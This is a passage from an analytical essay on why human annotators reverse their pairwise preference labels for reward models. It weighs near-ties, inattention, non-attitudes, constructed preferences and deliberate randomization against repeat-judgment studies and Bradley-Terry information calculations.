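An annotator might have similar reasons for choosing a response that a company considers clearly worse. For example, she might prefer a blunt refusal to a helpful-looking answer because she suspects the answer is made up. Failing a check question, like answering a repeated question inconsistently, may therefore not be a sign of carelessness. But the study doesn't show that people who change their answers have good reasons, and people speaking to a researcher probably pay more attention than people clicking through a batch alone.

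### How much one label reveals

The Bradley-Terry model also gives a mathematical reason to keep close pairs. Suppose a company wants to estimate the margin d of one pair from many labels, and annotator sensitivity is 1. If p is the model's probability that an annotator chooses A, each choice of A raises the estimate in proportion to 1 − p, and each choice of B lowers it in proportion to p. Most labels therefore barely move the estimate when A is nearly certain to win, while every label moves it substantially when the responses are close.

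The average of the squared force measures how much one label reveals about the margin. Statisticians call it the *Fisher information*. Since A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p,

information per label = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

After n labels, the standard error of the estimated margin is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). The last column of the table lists the number of labels needed, by this formula, to bring the standard error down to 0.2.

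| Probability of choosing A (p) | Margin (d) | Information per label | Probability of a flip | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.02 | 2,525 |

Flips occur with probability 2p(1 − p), and each label's information about the margin is p(1 − p), exactly half of that. So if annotators are attentive and the model is right, the pairs with the most flips are also those where each label is most informative. A filter that drops these pairs would remove the most informative labels first.

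When people always choose the same option, their choices reveal little about how much more they value it. In an example from Davidson and Marschak, everyone prefers six cents to five cents and $5,000 to nothing, so both choices have a probability of 1. A researcher who saw only how often people made each choice could not tell that the second difference is larger.

Thurstone warned in 1927 that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable measures of the distance between two items. His formula for weighting them gives the 0.55 about nine times the weight of the 0.99, while the Bradley-Terry model gives it 25 times the weight. The models differ mainly in how they treat rare upsets, so how much more weight close pairs should get depends on which model is right.

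### Which close pairs are worth keeping

A company cares less about the margin of any single pair than about what it can learn from the pair about other prompts. Suppose a reward model gives points for numbered steps and for a warning about bleach. If careful annotators are evenly torn between the two responses about the wine stain, the steps and the warning must be worth about the same, which is useful for many other questions about cleaning. HelpSteer's two paragraphs on the history of the bed would also be a near-tie, but only because they are so similar that they would tie whatever annotators valued.

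Suppose a response's score is a sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, and p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. The information one label carries about a weight is then p(1 − p) times the square of the difference between the responses on that feature. The first factor is largest when the scores are close, but the second is near zero when the responses are nearly identical. Close pairs therefore include some of the most useful comparisons and some of the least useful.

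Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied the similar problem of what an observer can learn about a person's priorities from their yes-or-no decisions. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a possible heart attack. The best policy is to treat anyone whose probability of a heart attack is above a threshold that depends on how the doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. A doctor with a threshold of 20% considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

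Decisions about patients who are certainly having a heart attack, or certainly not, don't help locate the threshold, because every sensible doctor treats the first group and sends the second home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if all cases are this obvious, no method can reliably locate the threshold, however many decisions it uses. When there are uncertain cases, the number of decisions needed is inversely proportional to the share of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their result guarantees an estimate within five percentage points of the threshold, with 95% confidence, after 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are only a tenth as common, the guarantee requires 738.

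This supports the claim that difficult choices reveal how people weigh one good against another. It is only an analogy for near-ties between responses, because the doctor is unsure about the facts, not her priorities. A doctor in the model would make the same decision each time she saw the same patient record. Laidlaw and Russell therefore show that cases near the point where a decision changes are informative, but not that reversals are. They also assume that the observer knows each patient's true probability and that the doctor minimizes expected loss, though she may ignore some of the data.

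The argument from Fisher information also depends on attention. A label from an annotator with sensitivity s carries s²·p(1 − p) of information. On an exact tie, an annotator with s = 0.2 flips half the time, as does an attentive annotator with s = 1, but each of her labels carries one twenty-fifth as much information. The company would need 2,500 of her labels to match 100 from the attentive annotator, so the fact that flips are common on close pairs doesn't justify keeping her judgments.

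Even an attentive annotator is easier to sway on a close pair. Suppose she slightly favors whichever response appears on the left, as if its margin were 0.4 larger. On an exact tie, this raises her chance of choosing the left response from 50% to 60%. If she already prefers the left response by a margin of 3, her chance rises only from 95.3% to 96.8%. A company that doesn't vary the order, or doesn't account for it, will mistake part of this position effect for a real preference, and the error will be greatest on the pairs the formula ranks as most informative.

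If a reward model puts the wrong response first on a near-tie, such as two paragraphs about the history of the bed, the user still gets an answer that is almost as good, so a precise estimate of that one margin has little practical value to the company. But a reward model that gives too little weight to bleach warnings could also favor the wrong response on other prompts, including some where the margin is wide.

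## The case that some flips show no settled preference

Suppose an annotator compares two answers about whether cities should tax land instead of buildings, one saying yes and the other no. She reads both carefully and picks the first. A week later she reads them again, just as carefully, and picks the second. Each time, the answer she picked seemed clearly better to her. But she had never thought about land taxes before, so she had no settled preference to record.

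An annotator who flips may have had no opinion and answered because the task required it. Or she may have formed a new opinion each time from whatever came to mind. In both cases, neither carelessness nor a near-tie explains the flip.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of non-attitudes in 1964, after studying people who answered the same policy questions months apart. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero for many respondents on many issues. People may answer without a settled opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Even well-informed people lack stable opinions on questions they haven't considered before, and annotators probably face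 many such questions.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling it. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had earlier found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the one they had turned down. To explain this kind of instability, the political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that a person holds many considerations that bear on a question, some of them in conflict, and answers from the few on her mind at the time. An annotator who strongly favors the numbered steps on some days and the warning about bleach on others is constructing her preference in this way.

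Random utility theory can also describe an annotator with no settled preference, by making the random part of each response's value very large. But the theory usually treats that part as noise, while a preference she constructs while answering may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the responses. If so, a company that always asks the same way will get consistent answers that depend on how it asked.

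### How they differ from indifference

An indifferent annotator thinks the two responses are about equally good. If a company slightly improves one of them, she should start to favor it. Someone with a non-attitude, meaning no opinion about the responses, has no reason to, and someone torn between two strong considerations will hardly notice the improvement.

The table compares three annotators who each choose response A half the time. The first is indifferent, with a margin of zero and a sensitivity of 1. The second has a non-attitude, so the margin has no effect on her choices. The third has a margin of 3 in favor of A on half the occasions and a margin of 3 in favor of B on the other half. The improvement adds 0.4 to the margin.

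| Annotator | Chooses A | Chooses A after the improvement | Flip rate, repeats on separate occasions | Flip rate, same consideration in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Non-attitude | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Constructed preference | 50% | 52% | 50% | 9% |

All three annotators flip at the same rate on separate occasions. The improvement distinguishes the indifferent annotator from the other two, but reliably telling 60% from 50% takes nearly 400 choices for each version, so a company would have to pool many pairs. Repeating the pair a minute later would identify the third annotator, except that anyone who remembers her first answer will also look consistent.

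A simpler approach is to offer "equally good" and "can't judge" as separate options, so that an indifferent annotator and one with no opinion can give different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, but they don't pair it with an option for ties.

Their formal framework also leaves out ties. An annotator can prefer the first response, prefer the second, or have no preference, and the framework assumes that someone with a preference will almost always repeat it. They conclude that an annotator whose repeated choices match only about half the time is probably producing non-attitudes. But a careful annotator's choices would also match about half the time if the repeated pairs were mostly near-ties.

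The distinction also affects the remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop or downweight non-attitudes. For constructed preferences they would change the question, for example by asking about accuracy and clarity separately, but neither remedy suits a near-tie.

### Different scores for similar material

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two public datasets, which contain ratings rather than choices between two options. The first, PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), was built from 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they didn't see. For the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts, on a scale from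 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings. They counted an inconsistency when one annotator's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points, which they considered too large to be ordinary rating noise. In PRISM they found 136 inconsistencies, about 20% of the similar pairs they examined, and 27% of the annotators had at least one. In PluriHarms, all 14 pairs of similar prompts produced inconsistencies, and 91% of annotators had at least one.

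These figures depend heavily on what counts as similar, and they are not flip rates. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the prompts or the responses were not identical, so the annotator may have preferred one response to the other. The 100% figure for PluriHarms seems to mean that, for each pair of prompts, at least one person gave the two widely different scores, which is unsurprising when about 100 people rated both. The appendix results are for individual comparisons instead, and the gap is 15 points or more in 36% of them for PluriHarms and 55% for a much larger pool of similar pairs from PRISM.

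### The 44 identical repeats

The closest the study comes to a true repeat is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which the same annotator gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by what they thought had caused the difference:

| Classification | Cases | Share | Example |
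|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

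They reasoned that an annotator might see the Kanye West answer as balanced one time and evasive the next. They could find no reasonable preference that would explain the gap for the geocache answer. They classed the answer that repeated the user's words as a measurement artifact, because a score of 47 for an obvious failure suggested that the annotator hadn't read it.

The percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. The 44 would be alarming out of 60 identical repeats but a minor concern out of 2,000.

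The categories also rest on the researchers' own judgment. For each case they asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it, and they answered no for exchanges such as greetings. They reported that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes, and that none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. They present this pattern as support for their categories, but it partly follows from their own decisions about which preferences were plausible. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

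The repeats may not have happened on separate occasions either. After the opening prompt in PRISM, participants saw two responses at a time, both from the same model, and a model may well produce the same text twice when the message is simple. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanked the model for its advice and the reply mentioned tips on investing. It seems more likely that this reply appeared twice on one screen than that the user had the same exchange in two conversations. If so, the scores of 100 and 50 can't show a change of mind over time, and the user may have assumed that one of the identical replies was supposed to score higher.

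The slider may also have caused some of the gaps. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, which is surprisingly many for a slider with no visible numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have left it there.

A real change in a rating may not flip a preference. An annotator might rate an adequate greeting at 50 because it is nothing special, or at 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and still choose it over a rude greeting every time. But two responses rated 70 and 72 could easily swap order if either rating moved by a few points, well below the 15-point threshold. The 44 cases show that people can use a rating scale erratically, but not how often the same people would reverse a choice.

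### Sensitivity to wording in PluriHarms

No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for prompts they judged equivalent. On three such pairs, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems 100 and a similar request in different technical language 0.

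They interpret these gaps as constructed preferences because they think annotators were reacting to wording. But the two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Annotators rated the first 80 on average and the second 65, so as a group they saw a difference. The first asks how to override controls while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks for a plan to maximize power output, which could sound less like sabotage to someone who doesn't know much about reactors.

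Ghafouri and colleagues also found four pairs of prompts in which they thought one was clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the annotator rated the less harmful prompt at least 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. That is hard to explain as a considered judgment, though the annotator may have misread the scale.

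### Whether consistent annotators judge differently

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the overall results. In PluriHarms, the half of annotators who scored as more consistent rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If the less consistent annotators were only adding random noise, their average rating should have been about the same.

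This analysis measures inconsistency differently, using prompts that the researchers grouped by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and that are not repeated or even equivalent. For each annotator, they divided how much her scores varied within a theme by how much they varied in random groups of the same number of prompts. A ratio well below 1 counted as consistent, and a ratio near 1 suggested weak or absent preferences.

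Prompts within a theme, however, can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives 80 to everything that touches on privacy will have a low ratio. One who gives 10 to harmless privacy questions and 90 to dangerous ones will have a higher ratio, even though she might give the same scores a week later. The 13-point difference may therefore show that people who react to the topic are stricter than people who react to the details. Strict annotators also have less room to vary, because many of their scores are near the top of the scale.

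To see whether filtering would matter, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether the majority rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half of annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives a count of 17 out of 150, or 11%. Keeping only the less consistent half changed 11 labels. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the prompts, so the 18.6% figure may combine the effects of two opposite filters.

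Either figure shows that the choice of annotators can affect the label, but not that the filtered labels are more accurate. PluriHarms has no correct answers to compare them with. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, and keeping a stricter group of annotators will move some of those above 50. Keeping a random half of the annotators would also change some labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many.

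Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. They conclude that companies can't screen for inconsistency in advance, which is reasonable for the traits they tested. They also conclude that the problem isn't confined to "bad annotators". Age, income and political views are poor guides to effort, so the lack of a link with them doesn't rule out carelessness. The better evidence is their estimate that differences between themes made up about 51% of the remaining variance, compared with about 11% for differences between annotators.

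They say that it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting on these measures would improve a reward model.

### Could inattention explain it?

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inattentive annotators would also have made mistakes on plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts. Li and colleagues had placed three attention checks among the PluriHarms prompts and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. The remaining annotators rated the plainly harmful prompts 92 on average and the plainly harmless ones 7.

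Passing three checks doesn't prove that someone read all 150 prompts. An annotator whose attention lapses on a fifth of them has about an even chance of being alert for all three checks. But the results for individual pairs support the reply, because someone clicking at random would have been erratic on all three equivalent pairs. Only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in software and 24% for the reactor pair.

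Skimming is harder to rule out, because a person who reads quickly can understand a question about a banker's degree but miss the point of one about boron levels. Even if annotators read everything carefully, large gaps on hard prompts could mean they were unsure how harmful the prompts were, not that they had no view.

The reply is weaker for PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that generic content produced non-attitudes while value-laden content mostly produced constructed preferences, and that inattention wouldn't follow this pattern. But their own judgments about the content helped determine the classifications. A bored participant might also be especially likely to rate a stock greeting without thinking.

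### Flipping on purpose

An annotator who sees merit in both responses may change her answer on purpose so that each wins once. Economists call this *deliberate randomization* and have suggested that people do it to hedge against a bad result or avoid regret. Such an annotator may have a stable preference for a mixture of the two responses, which she can't express by choosing one.

Agranov and Ortoleva tested this in 2017 by asking 80 people to choose between lotteries. They first asked each of ten questions three times, with other questions in between. Later they told participants that each question would be repeated three times in a row, and people still switched. Poor memory or a change of mood is unlikely to explain switches made within seconds. People who switched more when the repeats were spaced out also tended to switch more when they came in a row, which Agranov and Ortoleva took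 as evidence that the spaced reversals were deliberate too.

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment and tracked participants' mouse movements. When the repeats were spaced out, 84% of participants switched at least once, compared with 65% when the repeats came in a row. When they came in a row, the mouse tended to curve toward the other option on the first choice and then take a straighter path on the next two. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as a sign that people planned a set of answers and then carried it out.

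The 84% is less striking than it sounds, because someone who picks her favorite lottery 95% of the time has about a 79% chance of switching at least once across ten questions shown three times each. Also, 24% of participants switched on spaced questions where one lottery was plainly better, which was clearly not a sensible plan. The 65% is harder to dismiss because participants knew about the repeats and could easily have given the same answer again.

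Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that most inconsistency has a simpler cause: people flip more when two options are closer in value. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani had reported this pattern for lotteries in 2022. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that differences in value did little to predict switching, but their questions were either very hard, with options close in value, or very easy. Once their analysis separated the two kinds, little variation in value remained that could explain switching.

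Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments to separate the two explanations. In the first, each participant faced 57 pairs of lotteries. The researchers used 20 pairs to estimate how much the person valued different sums, then predicted how inconsistent that person would be on the other 37, most of which were neither very close nor very easy. People were more consistent when the estimated difference in value was larger. Participants could also choose to randomize explicitly, at no cost. If their flips had also come from a wish to randomize, the proportions in their repeated choices should have matched the mixtures they chose explicitly. The researchers rejected that hypothesis.

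The second experiment let people leave the decision to a coin toss. When the researchers halved all the prizes, which brought the options closer in value, participants used the coin more often. This suggests that people who often reverse their choices might also like to randomize because close options encourage both, even if neither habit causes the other.

In the third experiment, the coin toss sometimes cost money. Participants chose a costly toss only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 never chose one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomize when offered the option, but they deny that this explains most of the inconsistency researchers usually observe.

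Annotators probably have even less reason to randomize, since no prize depends on their choice. If some do it anyway, it may be detectable. An annotator who wants each response to win once, and who recognizes the repeated pair, will flip every time. Across many repeats, that could push her flip rate above one half, which neither random clicking nor indifference should do.

The lottery experiments are weaker evidence against constructed preferences. Suppose a participant feels cautious half the time and adventurous the other half, and strongly prefers one lottery when cautious and another when adventurous. She will choose each about equally often, so an estimate based on her choices will put the two lotteries close together in value, even though they never seemed close to her.

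## Whether flips follow the pair or the person

If careless annotators cause most flips, a small group of people should produce a large share of them, on easy pairs as well as hard ones. If near-ties are the main cause, nearly everyone should flip now and then, mostly on the same hard pairs. A third possibility is that flips depend on the combination of person and pair, because a near-tie for one annotator can be an easy choice for another. Neither a list of careless annotators nor a list of hard pairs would then predict flips well.

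To tell these patterns apart, many people must each judge the same pairs more than once. In PluriHarms, the theme of a prompt mattered more than the annotator, but nobody rated the same prompt twice. Some researchers have had people repeat their judgments, but mostly when labeling texts, choosing between patients or picking lotteries.

### Choices between AI responses, three days apart

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated their judgments three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first called it "slightly better". They were less consistent when they had first reported a smaller margin, as the near-tie explanation predicts.

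The 15-point difference is weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +37 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in six. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they treat the 75 repeats as independent although they came from only ten people. One or two erratic participants who often answered "slightly better" could have created the gap, which would then reflect those participants rather than the pairs they judged. The researchers nevertheless built their model on "much better" judgments alone, citing the low consistency of the "slightly better" group. That may have been sensible, because people presumably mean something by "slightly", but the repeats do little to justify it.

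The flip rate is also uncertain, because some of the 24 preferences that participants failed to repeat (32%) may have changed to "about the same" rather than reversed. In the study's main data, participants answered "about the same" 18% of the time. If they did so equally often on the repeats, 13 or 14 of the 24 were ties and the true flip rate was about 14%. People who had already stated a preference were probably less likely to call the pair a tie, so the true rate was probably between 14% and 32%.

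Near-identical responses don't explain the changes. For each participant, an AI model had screened 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the largest differences that reflected the participant's personal details. Participants also failed to reproduce a quarter of their "much better" judgments. If all of those were flips, that rate would correspond to only about an 85% chance of choosing the favored response in each judgment, which is a weaker preference than "much better" suggests.

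With seven or eight repeats per person, each person's self-consistency has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is far too large to show whether some of the ten participants were less consistent than others.

### The same texts, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues collected enough repeated labels to compare people with items, although the items were short texts, not pairs of responses. After two weeks, the 16 crowdworkers changed 25.8% of their labels. The rate was lowest (19.5%) when they judged whether a word in a sentence referred to anything, and highest (30.8%) when they judged whether a text was positive, negative or objective.

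Consistency varied much less between annotators than between texts. The most consistent annotator repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%. The standard deviation was 4.3 points across annotators and 16.3 across texts. Chance inflates both figures, especially the one for texts, because each annotator's rate comes from 200 texts and each text's rate from only 16 annotators. Chance alone would produce standard deviations of about 3 points across annotators and 11 across texts. Removing its effect leaves standard deviations of about 3 and 12 points, so texts still varied about four times as much as annotators.

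None of the 16 annotators could have clicked at random throughout. Two of the four tasks offered two labels and the other two offered three, so someone clicking at random would repeat about 42% of their labels.

The study's design affected these figures, however. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, which probably raised the flip rate. They also recruited only workers with a perfect approval record and based their results on the 16 of 30 who came back and finished everything. Careless workers were less likely to get through both steps, so an unscreened workforce would probably vary more.

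Some texts are judged less consistently than others, but they aren't easy to find. The experts' marks in this study didn't explain the agreement figures, and a company that asked experts to mark the hard pairs in advance might do no better.

The results also conflict with the flip rate that Liu and colleagues assume for a fully careful annotator, which is 1% in their main simulations and at most 10%. Abercrombie and colleagues' most consistent annotator changed 18.5% of their labels. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary batch would contain fewer contested items, but the gap is large.

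A much smaller example comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of how often research papers use contrasts such as "rather than". Two annotators labeled examples of these contrasts, with "annoying" as one possible label, and each unknowingly relabeled 80 of them. One kept the same label on 61 (76%) and the other on 67 (84%), a difference that chance could explain.

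The second annotator also became stricter. This annotator called 5.6% of the examples from recent papers annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch and the examples came in random order, which suggests that the annotator applied a different standard on the second day. If an annotator's standard shifts between two showings of the same examples, some labels will change even if she reads carefully both times.

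### Close calls for a particular person

A pair's average flip rate doesn't show whether different people find different pairs difficult. *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, measured how close each choice was for each participant. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Boerstler and colleagues had studied the same kind of choice in 2024 with fewer than 50 participants. Keswani and colleagues analyzed responses from 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks.

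Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, so each participant saw each one between six and ten times. The researchers changed the order of the features and the side each patient appeared on, which made the repeats harder to recognize.

In two of the six comparisons, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. The other four were more evenly balanced, and participants were significantly less stable on them. On average, participants gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If someone does so 6% of the time, two of their answers to the same comparison, picked at random, will differ about 11% of the time. At 20%, they will differ about 32% of the time.

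Keswani and colleagues estimated how close each choice was for each person from that person's answers to the comparisons that were not repeated. They worked out how much weight the person gave to each feature, added up the weighted features for each patient, and took the difference between the two totals. Participants' answers were less stable on the comparisons that this method marked as close for them.

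Using separate choices for the estimate was important because, when a researcher checks an estimate of a person's values against the same choices used to make it, "mistakes" can appear to cluster near ties even if the person chose at random. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani took the same precaution in their 2022 work on decisions under risk, estimating each person's attitude to risk from half of their bets and predicting the other half. They still found that people more often chose the option with the lower estimated value when the two options were close. They counted departures from an estimate, not flips, but their result supports the same explanation.

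Closeness had a modest effect in the kidney study. Stability was about 4 points higher for each additional unit of distance from a tie. By this estimate, moving from an exact tie to a choice that someone should make the same way 95% of the time would add about 13 points, while the simple Bradley-Terry formula implies about 30. A sum of weighted features may be a crude measure of what a person values, and errors in the estimated margins would weaken the observed relationship.

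People also differed in ways that closeness didn't explain. After allowing for it, the researchers put the remaining variation at 0.131 between participants and 0.039 between comparisons. These can't be ordinary variances, since a score between 0.5 and 1 can't vary that much, but they suggest that, closeness aside, the person mattered more than the comparison.

Some of these personal differences don't look like carelessness. Participants who considered more features or took longer to answer were less stable. Someone rushing through the survey would answer quickly, and deciding everything by the waiting list would make a participant very stable. Some participants also came to rely on fewer features from one session to the next, while others varied with no clear direction.

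Keswani and colleagues estimated closeness from participants' choices, so their measure combines margin and sensitivity. This biases it toward the near-tie explanation. A participant who often lost concentration would appear to give every feature little weight, which would make all of their choices seem close. Their flips would then count as evidence for near-ties even if lapses had caused them. The attention checks limit this problem but don't remove it.

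### When researchers create the near-tie

Economists can test this more directly by adjusting a lottery until a person is almost indifferent. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, did this with 89 students in the Netherlands. Each student chose between two lotteries, and a computer then adjusted one of the prizes according to the answer. After seven choices, the student should have been close to indifferent. At the end of this part of the experiment, each student faced one of these final choices again. Of the 89 students, 70.8% gave the same answer and the other 26 flipped.

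A flip rate of 29% is substantial for a second showing in the same session. Aydogan and Gao found it satisfactory given how close the options were, and noted that reversal rates of up to a third are common in such experiments. The flips also had no clear direction, with the second answer implying a higher indifference point in 11 of the 26 cases and a lower one in the other 15.

But if the students were indifferent and answered independently each time, about half should have flipped, and chance can't explain the shortfall. Memory could explain it if about 42% of the students remembered and repeated their first answer and the rest chose as if by coin toss, which would give a flip rate of 29%. Or the procedure may not have reached the point where the students were indifferent. A student who chose the same lottery 82% of the time would also flip on 29% of repeats.

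A flip rate well below 50% doesn't show that a pair has a wide margin. The experiment can't show how much the students differed from one another, because each repeated only one choice.

### Learning and true indifference

Some people may flip because they are still working out what they want. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) compared this explanation with true indifference. They asked 308 people in the UK and Germany to choose from 15 sets of two, three or four lotteries and showed every set five times. Participants received no feedback and could avoid choosing at a small expected cost.

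People became faster and more consistent with practice. In the final round, the choices of 57.5% of participants fitted a single ranking of the lotteries with no ties, nearly twice the share in the first round. Similarly, an annotator who changes an answer between the first and second showing may be improving, so a company that penalizes the change could be discouraging learning. But participants may simply have remembered their earlier choices or settled on an easy rule, as some of those in the kidney study seem to have done.

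To test for indifference, Dohmen and Gerasimou checked whether a person's reversals fit the rest of their choices. Suppose someone picks lottery A over B in one round and B over A in another. If A and B are truly tied, any lottery the person prefers to A should also beat B. This check guards against the problem Davidson and Marschak foresaw in calling every reversal a tie.

About a quarter of participants passed this kind of test across all 75 decisions, and nearly half of those had at least one tie. So about one participant in eight behaved exactly like someone with real ties who makes no errors. Ties alone can't explain the choices of the other three-quarters. Near-ties might still account for many of their reversals, because one stray answer in 75 can be enough to fail the test.

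Participants with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability tended to be more consistent, so an annotator who flips more often than others is not always making less effort. An annotator who finds long technical responses hard to follow may read every word and still flip more often than a colleague who skims them. A company might have reason to give her different work whatever the cause of her flips, but paying her to concentrate harder would help only if she were flipping because she wasn't concentrating.

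### Looking for random answers

If a group includes people who answer at random, a few of them should have very low self-consistency. Data from *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014) can be used to check this. In the study, 781 Dutch diabetes patients replied to a questionnaire with nine choices between two lifestyle programs. Each choice appeared twice, once with only the two programs and once with the option of joining neither.

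On average, patients were consistent on 93% of the choices, but this figure is inflated because Veldwijk and colleagues counted everyone who opted out as consistent. Patients opted out 46% of the time when they could, so all the inconsistent answers came from the other 54%. The flip rate among people who chose a program both times was therefore about 13%.

The lowest score was six consistent answers out of nine, and only 0.2% of patients, one or two people, scored that low. If 5% of the patients, or 39 people, had ticked boxes at random, including the opt-out box, about 24 of them should have scored six or lower. The flips in this survey therefore came almost entirely from people who were not answering at random.

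The patients may have been unusually conscientious, because fewer than a third of those who received the questionnaire returned it and because the choices concerned their own health. Paid annotators working through a large batch have more reason to rush. People who always ticked the first box, or always opted out, would also have scored as perfectly consistent.

### Whose fault is it?

Some inconsistency arises from how an organization runs a task. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* (Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues, 2017) reports face-to-face interviews with 1,296 people in five Chinese cities. Each person valued ten health states described using EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that covers five dimensions of health, such as mobility and pain. For each state, they said how many years in full health would be as good to them as ten years in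 that state.

The study counted an answer as inconsistent when someone gave a higher value to a state that was no better on any dimension. Such an inconsistency is a contradiction between answers to two different questions, not a flip. It is closer to failing a check question, because one of the states is plainly better.

Of the respondents, 573 (44%) made at least one such contradiction, but most of them did so rarely, which suggests that carelessness was not widespread. The 499 with slight inconsistency contradicted themselves on 5.6% of the pairs of states that had a clear order, and the 74 with severe inconsistency on 18.9%. The average across all respondents was about 3%. At these rates, a company that dropped every annotator who had ever contradicted themselves would lose nearly half its annotators over a small share of the judgments.

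Yang and colleagues then looked for causes. Respondents seen by one of the 20 interviewers were about seven times as likely to be severely inconsistent as those seen by the median interviewer. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 28, because there were few severe cases. With 20 interviewers, one was also likely to look unusual by chance, though probably not by this much. The interviewer may also have met more difficult respondents.

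The effect of experience is harder to dismiss because it held across interviewers. The relative risk of severe inconsistency fell by about half for roughly every 20 interviews an interviewer had already done. Respondents also gave fewer slightly inconsistent answers when the interviewer had spent longer on a practice example. Each respondent was interviewed only once, so the improvement apparently came from interviewers getting better at explaining the task.

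Respondents' own characteristics mattered too. Men had more than twice the relative risk of severe inconsistency, which Yang and colleagues think may reflect less engagement with the task. Age and education had no clear effect. People who spent longer on the ten valuations were slightly more likely to be inconsistent, perhaps because they were confused. Slow answers also went with more inconsistency in the kidney study, so a company that times annotators to find careless ones could miss people who are struggling.

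Most annotators have written instructions, worked examples and a screen layout instead of an interviewer. If the instructions don't say whether a warning about bleach matters more than clear steps, an annotator may choose differently on different days. Her flip would appear in her record even though clearer instructions could have prevented it.

### How much each cause explains

The table gives the main results as the share of repeats on which people changed their answer. It includes Laba and colleagues' survey about medications.

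| Study | What people judged again | Time between showings | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Pairs of AI responses | Three days | Between about 14% and 32% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Contested texts | Two weeks | 26% |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | Contrasts in research papers | Within the labeling task | 16% and 24% |
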